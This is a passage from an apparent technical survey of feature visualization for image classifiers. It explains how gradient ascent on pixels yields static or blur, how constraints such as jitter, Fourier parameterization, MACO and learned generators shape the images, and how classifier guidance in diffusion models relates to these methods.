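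A second classifier may be a better check on large photographs. Borji made images for ResNet-152, a network trained on ImageNet, and tested them on VGG-16, which has a different design. VGG-16 gave the original label to only 10% of them, and to none when the changes were largest. But an attacker who knows about the second network can optimize against both, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their ensemble of three networks in 2014.

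## From 2015: why the images look noisy or blurry, and what makes them recognizable

Gradient ascent on pixels without constraints usually produces an image that looks like static, largely because of how gradients travel back through the network. People add constraints such as decay or blur to suppress the static. The resulting images have soft shapes, largely because of these constraints, and often repeat the same ear or cup handle across the picture.

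Any image can be described as a sum of waves of brightness and color. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, as in a sky that gets paler toward the horizon. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. In photographs, the low frequencies are much stronger than the high ones, but unconstrained gradient ascent produces images with far too much high frequency.

### Where the static comes from

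Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say in *Feature Visualization* that they don't fully understand why these patterns form, but they attribute an important part of the effect to strided convolutions and pooling, which networks use to shrink an image. A strided convolution moves its filter more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the filter's weights are 1 and a gradient of 1 arrives at each of its outputs, the gradients for pixels 2 to 6 are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. These stripes have the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold, and they are unrelated to goldfish or any other class. Pooling can have a similar effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighboring values, so the gradient goes back only to that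 value.

In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues tentatively proposed another cause of the noise. The first layer of a convolutional network contains edge filters for different frequencies. On photographs, the five lowest-frequency filters had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five highest-frequency filters. The next layer may need larger weights for the high-frequency filters to use both kinds of information. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by these same weights, so high-frequency changes to the image would receive larger gradients.

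Some of the static may also be useful to the network. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier evidence that networks classify photographs partly by high-frequency features that people can't recognize. If so, removing all the static from an image would also remove some of the features the network has learned.

The noise got worse with newer networks. For *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used the method of Olah and colleagues to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs, even though the method is meant to limit it. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

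### How the constraints produce blur

Yosinski and colleagues wrote the constrained procedure in a general form, in which each gradient step is followed by an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

```
x ← r( x + η × gradient )
```

They tried four such operations. Three of them (decay, Gaussian blur and setting the weakest pixels to zero) are familiar from the experiments of 2013 and 2014. The fourth sets pixels to zero if they contribute least to the score. It estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying each of its three color values by that value's gradient, adding the products and taking the absolute value of the sum. This also clears the background, which otherwise fills with patterns that each add a little to the score, because almost every pixel has a nonzero gradient.

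The same network gave very different pictures of a gorilla depending on the settings. With a blur of radius 1 every four steps and almost no decay, the images consisted mostly of low frequencies. With no blur and a decay of 30% per step, they showed high-frequency patterns. A weaker blur and zeroing half of the pixels left a sparse set of important regions. Since the network and the class stayed the same, we can't infer from these differences in softness how the network represents gorillas.

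The arithmetic of repeated blurring also suggests that fine detail survives only if the gradient keeps redrawing it. Under the first of these settings, a detail drawn 100 steps before the end goes through 25 blurs, which together equal a single blur of radius 5. Stripes ten pixels apart would keep less than 1% of their contrast.

Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared blurring the whole image with blurring only the latest gradient step. Blurring the whole image blurs older contributions repeatedly, so they spread into broad shapes while recent ones stay fairly sharp. Blurring only the latest step blurs each contribution once. For the class "king crab", whole-image blurring gave both coarse and fine structure, while blurring only the steps gave just fine detail. Replacing the Gaussian blur with a filter that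 smooths less made the details crisper.

Another common constraint penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, applied it to class images, having introduced it a year earlier for reconstructing photographs from a network's internal values in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). The penalty is called total variation:

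```
Σ over pixels of [ (difference to right neighbor)² + (difference to neighbor below)² ]^(β/2)
```

The exponent β controls how the penalty treats edges. Suppose a row of pixels goes from black (0) to white (1). With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the change is a single sharp jump or ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the penalty for the gradual change is only 0.1, so soft transitions are favored. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, while values of 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but made the images blurrier. They chose 2, accepting some blur to reduce artifacts.

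Smoothing also affects the repetition. According to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, a gradient step for "ostrich" strengthens the ostrich parts already in the image and begins new ones elsewhere, and the two effects can't be separated. Very strong smoothing tended to leave one blurry object in the middle. They therefore started with strong smoothing and then sharpened the picture, updating the center more often than the edges. This produced fewer duplicates but did not always leave a single object.

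Nguyen and colleagues traced the unnatural colors to the variety within a class. Bell peppers can be red, green or yellow, and ascent from noise may mix these colors. The researchers therefore grouped the training photographs of a class by appearance and started each run from the average of 15 similar ones. This improved the colors and layout, but the average already contains information about the class, so the resulting image is weaker evidence about the network than one made from a blank start. The network also sometimes ranked another label first, as when it classified two images made for "grocery store" as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Without constraints, ascent would almost certainly have put the target class first.

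### Correlated pixels, random shifts and waves

In June 2015, three Google employees brought these images to a wide public with the blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). They started from noise and adjusted it to raise the classifier's score for "banana". They report that this didn't work very well alone, but did once they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighboring pixels. They were surprised that networks trained to tell images apart contain "quite a bit of the information needed to generate images too".

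In their best-known example, the images made for the dumbbell class showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A rule about neighboring pixels contains nothing about arms, so the arms must have come from the network. The king crab images of Baust and colleagues also show people in the background holding the crab, as in some of the ImageNet photographs.

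The Google researchers also introduced random shifts, often called jitter, which move the image a few pixels in a random direction before each gradient calculation. In the three-pixel filter example, a shift of one pixel turns the gradients 1, 2, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 2, 1, and the average of the two is 1.5 everywhere. This cancels the stripes caused by the stride, but an eye or a petal several pixels wide largely survives. Jitter can therefore remove static without blurring the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted it and got larger and crisper structures for "tree frog".

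Olah and colleagues went further in 2017. At each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. An image keeps a high score through these changes only if the score doesn't depend on the exact position of single pixels.

They also changed what the gradient acts on. Their program stores the strength and position of each wave in the image instead of the pixel values, and multiplies each wave by a factor w that is larger for low frequencies. The chain rule applies this factor twice, once when the program computes the gradient and once when it turns the changed waves back into pixels:

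```
change in a wave = η × w² × (gradient for that wave)
```

If w is 1 divided by the frequency, a wave with 100 cycles across the image moves 1/10,000 as far as a wave with one cycle and the same gradient. Olah and colleagues used an optimizer that adapts the step size for each number, which reduces the gap to roughly a factor of 100. This Fourier parameterization adds no penalty, so every image that was an optimum before is still one, including the noisy ones, but ascent takes a different route and may end at a different optimum. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had only sped up the search or had also changed where it ended. With all other constraints switched off, the images still had fewer high-frequency patterns.

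According to Fel and colleagues, the method fails on newer networks no matter how many random transformations one adds. Their alternative, MACO, treats the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a collection of natural images such as ImageNet, and ascent changes only the phases, so the image can't contain more high-frequency energy than an average photograph. The only other aids MACO needs are random cropping and added noise.

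Fel and colleagues chose to optimize the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase. This choice also helps to show which features of an image come from the constraint and which come from the network. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds or rough cloth, so the constraint supplies natural texture but not recognizable objects such as sharks or daisies.

Natural magnitudes don't guarantee an informative image, though. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used MACO to picture the six internal features that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photograph, then checked whether the image preserved that decision. Top-1 accuracy was 92% for ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy rose to 99% with a sparse autoencoder, a small added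 network that re-expresses the internal values so that only a few are active at once. These runs maximized internal features, not a class score, so they don't show that MACO's class images fail in the same way.

*VITAL* (2025) uses more information from real images. The generated image has to activate the chosen unit and also produce internal values distributed like those from real photographs. In the paper's tests, the target network classified these images correctly more often than MACO's. CLIP, which had no part in making them, also recognized them much better than images from earlier methods. The field still lacks agreed benchmarks, according to the paper. Recognition by a second model is also an ambiguous measure, because it can come from either what the first network has learned or what the real photographs supplied.

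### Direct Ascent Synthesis

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) presents pictures made without a trained image generator. They show volcanic eruptions, Cambridge on a winter night and national flags, and most are easy to recognize. The method takes 100 gradient steps, which run in a few seconds on one graphics processor.

It uses CLIP models, so it doesn't maximize the probability of a class. It raises CLIP's usual match score between an image I and a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". With f(I) for the model's list of numbers for the image and u for its list for the text, this is

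```
score = cos( f(I), u )
```

Fort and Whitaker build the image from layers of different sizes, from 1 by 1 pixel to 224 by 224. The 1 by 1 layer is a single color for the whole picture, and the largest has a separate color for every pixel. The program enlarges all of them to full size and adds them up:

```
I = 1/2 + 1/2 × tanh( Σ_r enlarge(P_r) )
```

P_r is the layer with r by r pixels. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1. Ascent changes all the layers at the same time.

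The layers favor broad changes because each coarse pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the pixels it covers. In a layer with half the full resolution, one coarse pixel covers four neighboring pixels, assuming the simplest kind of enlargement, which copies each coarse pixel into a block. If the gradient is +1 at each of the four, the coarse pixel gets a gradient of 4, and a step along it raises all four pixels by four times as much as the finest layer would alone. If the gradients are +1, −1, +1 and −1, they add up to zero and the coarse pixel doesn't change. Even coarser layers strengthen the effect. Static can therefore grow only in the finest layers, while a dark sky or a bright cone of lava grows in many layers together.

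Fort and Whitaker make two random changes to the image before each gradient calculation. They shift it by up to 56 pixels in each direction and add pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The working image measures 336 by 336 pixels so that a shift never runs past its edge, and the program crops the center at the end. Each step uses 32 altered copies and averages the gradients from three CLIP models. They say one model would be enough, since the other two improve the images only marginally.

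In a comparison of three pictures, plain ascent on the pixels produces a noise-like pattern. Adding the random changes and the three models brings in some structure, but no coherent scene. Adding the layers as well gives a natural-looking picture. Fort and Whitaker say that neither the random changes nor the layers are sufficient alone, but the comparison doesn't include a picture made with only the layers.

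As in photographs, the finished image's power also falls off as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. But the layers push the image toward strong low frequencies whatever the description, so the spectrum shows that the constraint works and is little evidence of what CLIP has learned.

The finest layer alone can represent any image, including static, so noisy images with high scores are still possible. As with the Fourier parameterization, ascent approaches them more slowly, and a much longer run might bring back some of the static. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the layers prevent static so well.

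Fort and Whitaker also needed weighted phrases to guide the pictures. They gave "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to keep the description from appearing in the picture as text. Written words can raise a CLIP score, just as scattered fox ears can raise a class score, and the layers don't prevent this. They also gave "multiple exposure" a negative weight to discourage overlapping images, and gave phrases about lighting and rendering a positive weight to improve the look.

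The paper offers examples as evidence of quality but gives no standard score for quality or diversity, so it's hard to say how often the method fails or how it compares with a trained generator. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that quality varies between runs and descriptions, and that some CLIP models produced particularly bad pictures "without any obvious reason why". These results fit poorly with their conclusion that the seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models, especially as they generate new pictures only with CLIP. Their one example beyond CLIP applies the style of one picture to another. Training on ImageNet's 1,000 labels does much less to make a classifier distinguish a winter night from a summer one.

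### What the network contributes

Yosinski and colleagues, like Fort and Whitaker, think that classifiers, or models like CLIP, contain a good deal of information about how things look, which plain gradient ascent fails to bring out. The images Yosinski and colleagues made contained beetles with coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. They concluded that a network encodes a jaguar's four legs "to some extent", contrary to a common argument that it can identify the jaguar by its spots and ignore the legs. They suggested that earlier images were unrecognizable because the constraints had been too weak.

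Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, gives more weight to the constraint. The unconstrained result means nothing to a person, so researchers re-express it in terms of natural images. Offert considers this step an interpretation, made before anyone looks at the picture.

Both are partly right. Any accurate classifier gives high scores to photographs of bananas. With a constraint so strong that only real photographs were allowed, ascent would find a banana whatever else the classifier had learned, and the result would be no surprise. The interesting cases are therefore those in which a weak constraint is enough. Smoothness, random shifts and natural wave strengths are the same for every class, and none of them contains the shape of anything. When they are all that separates static from a recognizable ladybug, the spots and colors must come from the network. (Learned image priors,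 which have seen many photographs, lack this advantage.)

Zhu and Cangelosi's comparison of four networks supports this. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but MobileNet, a small convolutional network, filled the picture with repeated ladybugs, while the vision transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear outlines. The procedure and constraints were the same for every network, so these differences came from the networks.

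The constraint determines which of the many high-scoring images ascent finds. With CLIP, these include both unrecognizable and recognizable images. Freiberger and colleagues used gradient ascent to make an unrecognizable image that scored higher than famous paintings for the paintings' own titles. Fort and Whitaker used the same kind of model and score to make a recognizable image of a volcano. A recognizable result shows that the network responds to certain features of a volcano, but not that it responds to them more strongly than to static, or that a picture without them would score low.

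Researchers' choices add to the constraint's effect on how recognizable the images look. Yosinski and colleagues picked their four settings for the gorilla class from 300 random combinations after looking at the results, and they selected the most interpretable images for the other classes. This is reasonable for a visualization tool, but it makes the published images look better than those from a typical run.

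### How far to trust the pictures

A picture can come entirely from a network and still mislead people about what the network does with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by building networks that behave normally on photographs but yield arbitrary, unrelated pictures when someone tries to visualize a unit. Optimized images differ enough from photographs for a network to process them separately, so a designer can add parts that respond only to optimized images and determine the picture. Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks, which have no such added parts, process optimized images quite differently from photographs, so their visualizations can mislead too.

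Mahendran and Vedaldi had justified their constraints on the grounds that people use networks on natural images and have little interest in how they behave elsewhere. Smoother images may reduce the problem, but the network doesn't necessarily treat a smooth image like a photograph. A picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about what the network uses to recognize dumbbells, which one can test by giving it photographs of dumbbells with and without arms.

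In the 2026 pathology study, Gustav and colleagues maximized the class scores of a vision transformer for 8,192 steps, using the Fourier parameterization. Pathologists' agreement fell from 0.75 on real scans to 0.31 on the generated images, and the drop varied by tissue. The pathologists could still identify fat by its large empty bubbles and lymphocytes by their densely packed small nuclei, but they often disagreed about smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumors, which also look alike under the microscope. In a second test with eleven types of cancer, they hardly agreed on the finer distinctions. Agreement on real scans was also lower in that test, so the generated images don't account for all of the disagreement.

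The method may have caused part of the drop. Fel and colleagues reported that this parameterization fails on large modern networks, including vision transformers, and Gustav and colleagues didn't compare it with fixed magnitudes. They recommend treating the images as exploratory summaries of what a network has learned rather than as explanations of its decisions.

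## From 2016: maximizing a class score versus generating images like the training data

The constraints in the previous section are rough substitutes for something that probability theory defines exactly. To generate images of goldfish that resemble photographs of goldfish, one needs p(x|y), the distribution of images within the class. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule, and then the gradient with respect to the pixels, gives

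```
gradient of log p(x|y) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log p(y|x)
```

Log p(y) disappears because it doesn't depend on the image. The gradient of log p(x) points toward images that are more common, whatever they show, and the gradient of log p(y|x) points toward images whose label is more certain. Ascent on a classifier's confidence follows only the second gradient. Ascent on the class score follows a slightly different gradient, but ordinary training doesn't tie the overall level of the scores to p(x), so the score can't replace log p(x).

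### A perfect classifier with one pixel

Suppose an image consists of a single number x and there are two equally common classes. In class A, x follows a normal distribution centered at +1. In class B, it follows one centered at −1. Both have a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of class A:

```
p(A|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))
```

The probability of class A given x, p(A|x), is 88% at x = 1, the center of class A, and 99.9999998% at x = 10. Yet the density of class A at 10 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its peak, so the class almost never produces such a number. p(A|x) is still high there because it only compares the two classes, and class B produces such a number even more rarely.

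In this example, the gradient of log p(A|x) is 1 − tanh(x), the gradient of log p(x) is tanh(x) − x, and their sum is 1 − x.

| x | Gradient of log p(A\|x) | Gradient of log p(x) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.238 | −0.238 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.005 | −2.005 | −2 |

The gradient of log p(A|x) is positive everywhere, so maximizing the classifier's confidence increases x without limit. Maximizing p(x|A) stops at x = 1, where the gradients of log p(A|x) and log p(x) cancel. Sampling from p(x|A) gives numbers spread around 1. About two thirds of them lie between 0 and 2, and 16% are negative, so the classifier assigns those to class B, even though its probabilities are correct.

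Even a perfect classifier can therefore be most confident far from the data. Hein and colleagues attributed such confidence to the structure of ReLU networks, but this example contains no network. The result does depend on the two classes having the same spread. If class B had a standard deviation of 2, confidence in class A would peak at about 80% near x = 1.7, which is still not the center of class A. It would then fall, because very large numbers would more often come from the wider class.

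### The most probable image is not a typical one

With one pixel, the most probable member of class A is also fairly ordinary, but with many pixels it can be unlike nearly all the others. For the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet image, a standard normal distribution is densest at zero, yet nearly all its samples lie about 388 units away. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) and *SCOPED* (2025) both use this kind of example. If zero stood for the average photograph, the most probable image would be that blank average, while nearly every sample would differ from it at many pixels.

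Maximizing p(x|y) is therefore not a way to generate ordinary images of a class either. A generator has to sample, which takes some randomness. One way to get it is Langevin sampling, which follows the gradient of the log density and adds noise at every step. For class A in the example, the rule is

```
x ← x + (σ²/2) × (1 − x) + σ × (random number from a standard normal distribution)
```

With σ² = 0.1, each step moves x one twentieth of the way toward 1 and then shifts it at random. Over a long run, the values of x average 1 and have a standard deviation of about 1.01, almost exactly the spread of class A. Without the random shifts, x would settle at 1.

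### Prior, class and noise

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, applied this idea to pixel ascent. They split the gradient as Bayes' rule does and gave each part its own weight:

```
x ← x + ε₁ × (gradient of log p(x))
      + ε₂ × (gradient of log p(y|x))
      + random noise of size ε₃
```

The prior term makes the image more like images in general, the class term raises the classifier's confidence, and the noise term adds randomness so that the search finds different images. "Plug and play" refers to the class term, since a user can swap in another classifier without retraining the model that supplies the prior.

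Several older methods are special cases of this rule:

| Method | ε₁ (prior) | ε₂ (class) | ε₃ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained pixel ascent and adversarial perturbations | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel ascent with L2 decay | λ | 1 | 0 |

Setting ε₁ to zero amounts to assuming that all images, including static, are equally common. L2 decay corresponds to the Gaussian prior mentioned earlier, in which pixel values cluster around the average photograph with standard deviation τ. Under this prior, log p(x) is −||x||²/(2τ²) plus a constant, and its gradient is −x/τ², which gives the decay step.

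This prior describes photographs poorly. In the one-pixel example, a decay weight of 0.01 stops the ascent at x = 2.24 instead of x = 1, with a confidence of 98.9%. The prior also treats pixels as independent, so its typical samples look like TV static, and it doesn't favor a smooth image over a noisy one of the same vector length. Blurring and the other hand-made constraints are attempts to improve p(x).

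Adding noise to gradient ascent doesn't make up for the lack of a prior over images. In 2018, Jiang and colleagues combined a digit classifier's gradient with Langevin noise. When they put no constraint on the images, the results looked like static, because pixels that hardly affect the score kept random values.

The rule's class term is the gradient of the logarithm of the confidence, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this worked well. Olah and colleagues made what appears to be the same change, replacing the raw probability with its logarithm, but saw no improvement.

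### Searching with an image generator

Earlier in 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had replaced the hand-made constraints with a trained image generator (*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*). The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Their best results came from codes of 4,096 numbers. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the class score through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. Gradient ascent changes only the code, so the result is always an image that the generator can produce.

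Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the internal values of CaffeNet, the near-copy of AlexNet. They trained it partly with the method of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

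A GAN's generator learns through the discriminator's input gradient, and pixel ascent uses the same kind of gradient from a classifier. But the discriminator continues to train, so it can learn to reject a pattern that passes as real without looking real. In pixel ascent the classifier is fixed, so a pattern that raises the class score without looking like the class will continue to raise it. A GAN's generator may still produce only some kinds of real image.

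Jiang and colleagues added a discriminator directly to pixel ascent. Whenever it rated a generated image above 0.9 for realism, they retrained it on equal numbers of generated and real images. On CIFAR-10, a single run produced a variety of boats. A strong discriminator tended to trap the search near one kind of image, so they weakened it during exploration.

The generator-based images of 2016, such as single, centered table lamps and birds with natural colors, looked far more realistic than earlier ones. The same generator worked for a network that recognizes 205 kinds of places, though it had been trained only on ImageNet. Quality fell for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose designs differ more from CaffeNet's, and faces came out badly. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was.

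A generator trained on photographs might produce a convincing lamp regardless of what the classifier had learned. To test this, the researchers trained three classifiers, each on the 1,000 normal ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The copied images had shuffled quarters for one classifier, swapped color channels for another, and blurring for the third. Ascent on the altered classes produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out details, while ascent on the normal classes often produced whole, sharp objects. Because the generator was the same throughout, these differences must have come from the classifiers.

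They took the results as evidence that a classifier's output captures much of an object's overall structure, contrary to the 2014 conclusion that networks learn mostly local features. But with the same classifier, codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from later layers produced coherent objects. The generator therefore contributes a good deal of the coherence, even though the classifier can override it.

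Many runs for one class also ended in nearly the same picture, such as a close-up of a single cardoon plant against green. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* added a learned prior to address this. The prior came from a denoising autoencoder, a network that takes a noisy input and returns a cleaned-up version R(x). If the noise has standard deviation σ and is fairly weak, then

```
gradient of log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²
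```

So the direction from the noisy input to the cleaned one is roughly the direction in which inputs become more common, and the autoencoder doesn't have to compute p(x) to find it.

When Nguyen and colleagues tried this directly on pixels, the images became blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. It worked better on the generator's code. Without a prior term, the runs stayed on the same image, and when the term was too large, they drifted to generic images that didn't match the class. The best version used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Because the noise, set by ε₃, is so small, the procedure is close to plain gradient ascent on the code, and its images aren't strictly samples from p(x|y).

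The results were still good for the time. The table compares them with photographs and with AC-GAN, a GAN that takes class labels. "Recognized" is the share of images that a separate ImageNet classifier assigns to the intended class. "Varied classes" is the number of classes, out of 1,000, whose images are more diverse than those of the least diverse real class.

| Images | Size in pixels | Recognized | Varied classes |
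|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 999 |
| Plug and Play | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 829 |
| Plug and Play, shrunk | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | 847 |

A network not used to make the images therefore also assigned most of them to the intended class, though they were less varied than photographs. A generator can still produce fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some images scored highly for the requested caption but were unrecognizable to people.

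### Diffusion models

Most later image generators of this kind are diffusion models, which learn the gradient of log p(x) at many noise levels. Training takes a photograph, adds a known amount of random noise, and asks the network to predict the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. As with the denoising autoencoder, the best prediction reveals a direction toward more common images:

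```
gradient of log p(noisy image) = −(predicted noise) / (standard deviation of the noise)
```

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually adding back a smaller amount of fresh noise at each step. A run may take 250 steps. The starting noise looks the same as the static used to make fooling images, but here the gradient comes from a network trained on photographs at every noise level, including pure static, so it has learned how to move from static toward photographs.

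Diffusion models can also show what the most probable images look like. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, generated partly noisy images in the ordinary way, then switched to a rule that seeks the most probable clean image. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples at each noise level had a higher density than the image found this way. Switching early gave blank images, switching later gave cartoon-like drawings even though the training data contained no cartoons, and switching near the end gave blurry pictures.

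In another test on photographs of faces, blurring always raised the density, and more blur raised it more. Images that contained less information, as measured by compressed file size, also tended to have higher density, with a correlation of 97%. Karczewski and colleagues concluded that a good generator should avoid the regions of both highest and lowest density. Their rule finds the exact peak only for normal distributions, so even more probable images may exist.

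### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model supplies the gradient of log p(x), and a classifier can supply the gradient of log p(y|x). In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) combined the two on ImageNet. They trained the classifier on noisy images because it had to give useful gradients at every stage of the denoising. At each step, they shifted the diffusion model's proposed image along the classifier's gradient, multiplied by a guidance scale s. This scale corresponds to the weight of the class term relative to the prior term in the Plug and Play rule.

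In theory, a classifier scale of 1 should produce images from p(x|y). But with a diffusion model trained without labels, the finished images didn't look like the intended class, even though the classifier gave that class about 50% confidence. The failure must come from errors in the learned gradients or from the approximations in the sampling. With a scale of 10, confidence rose to nearly 100% and the images did match the class. More weight on the classifier thus made the images more recognizable, whereas in pixel ascent without a prior it makes them less so.

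The table shows the trade-offs of changing the scale. FID compares the statistics of an ImageNet classifier's internal activations on generated and real images, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones. Recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones, so it measures diversity.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
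|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the model trained with labels, raising the scale s from 1 to 10 improved precision slightly but reduced recall much more. Its FID, which depends on both, was best at a scale of 1. Dhariwal and Nichol explain this by noting that s times the gradient of log p(y|x) is the gradient of log p(y|x)^s. Raising probabilities to the tenth power increases the ratios between them, so 0.9 becomes 0.35 and 0.5 becomes 0.001, and the images concentrate where the classifier assigns the label the highest probability.

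Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guided sampling goes beyond this sharpening. They studied the same two normal distributions from the one-pixel example. Without extra guidance, their sampling equation turns starting noise of −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 1 and 2, which reproduces class A. With a guidance scale of 10, the same starting points end near 3.1, 3.5 and 4.1. These results are about half as spread out, and at 3.5 the density of class A is about 4% of its peak. The sharpened distribution peaks at 1.65. With a scale of 101, nearly all results lie near 10, where the perfect classifier was almost certain and class A has practically no members.

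Chidambaram and colleagues give another example in which two classes don't overlap at all. A perfect classifier is then 100% certain everywhere inside the target class, so sharpening changes nothing. Guided sampling still drifts to the edge farthest from the other class, because it passes through noisy images, where the classes do overlap and the classifier's gradient pushes away from the other class. They also constructed cases in which an arbitrarily small error in the learned gradients is enough for strong guidance to push samples outside the data. A prior therefore limits how far the class term pushes images only while that term is not too strong.

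*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* reports increasing the scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. But *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that the procedure can be read as a gradient-based attack on the classifier. It adds that guided images may do well on FID partly because the classifier's gradient suits measures that themselves rely on a classifier. *Generative Models* (2026) still calls the class term the "adversarial gradient". In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), guidance from a robust classifier gave a better FID than guidance from an ordinary one, and people clearly preferred the images.

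*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* proposes dropping the classifier. One diffusion network makes a prediction with the label and another without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference between them. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(y|x) equals the gradient of log p(x|y) minus that of log p(x), so this difference can replace the classifier's gradient.

Exaggerating the class may not be the main reason guidance works. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, found that at the scales people use, guidance makes each prediction of the clean image less accurate but improves the finished images. A network trained on squared error predicts an average of the possible clean images, and averages vary less than real images do. The researchers propose that guidance restores the missing variation. When they chose the scale to match the variation of real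 data, they got 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to the 7.5 users had settled on by hand, and they also came close to the published scales of ten other models. So the benefits of guidance are weak evidence that a stronger class term by itself makes images more realistic.

### Visualizing a feature as a distribution

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this line of thought to pictures of what a network has learned. Such a picture should activate the chosen part of the network and should also look natural enough for people to interpret. The researchers therefore look for a whole distribution of images, q, instead of a single best image. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they want the one closest to natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions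 and grows as they differ. With s(x) for the activation, the solution is

```
q(x) = p(x) × exp(β × s(x)) / Z
```

Here β increases with the required activation, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The constraint is "soft" because only the average activation has to reach the required level, so individual images may fall short. If s(x) is the logarithm of a classifier's confidence, exp(β × s(x)) is p(y|x)^β, the sharpened distribution from classifier guidance. With β = 1, q is p(x|y).

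Pixel ascent is an extreme case in this account. It maximizes the activation minus a hand-made penalty. That objective can also define a distribution, which narrows to the single highest-scoring image as it is sharpened without limit. That image may be as unrepresentative as the blank image at the center of the normal distribution, and it also depends on which images the penalty penalizes least.

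In a toy test on a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, the researchers compared the soft constraint with a hard cutoff that keeps only points above a threshold. They matched the average score of the two methods and measured how far each moved the distribution, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. At the highest of three levels, the soft constraint moved it by 0.51 and the cutoff by 0.62. The soft constraint would necessarily do better on KL divergence, which it minimizes by definition, but this test used a different measure.

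To generate realistic images, their method, EnergyDPS, uses the activation's gradient to guide a diffusion model. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished image, computes the gradient at that estimate, and adjusts the noisy image to raise the activation. The researchers compared EnergyDPS with two other methods on 100 randomly chosen internal features of DINOv3, a vision network. One was MACO, the method with fixed wave strengths, and the other was DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that activate the feature. They tuned all three to similar activation levels.

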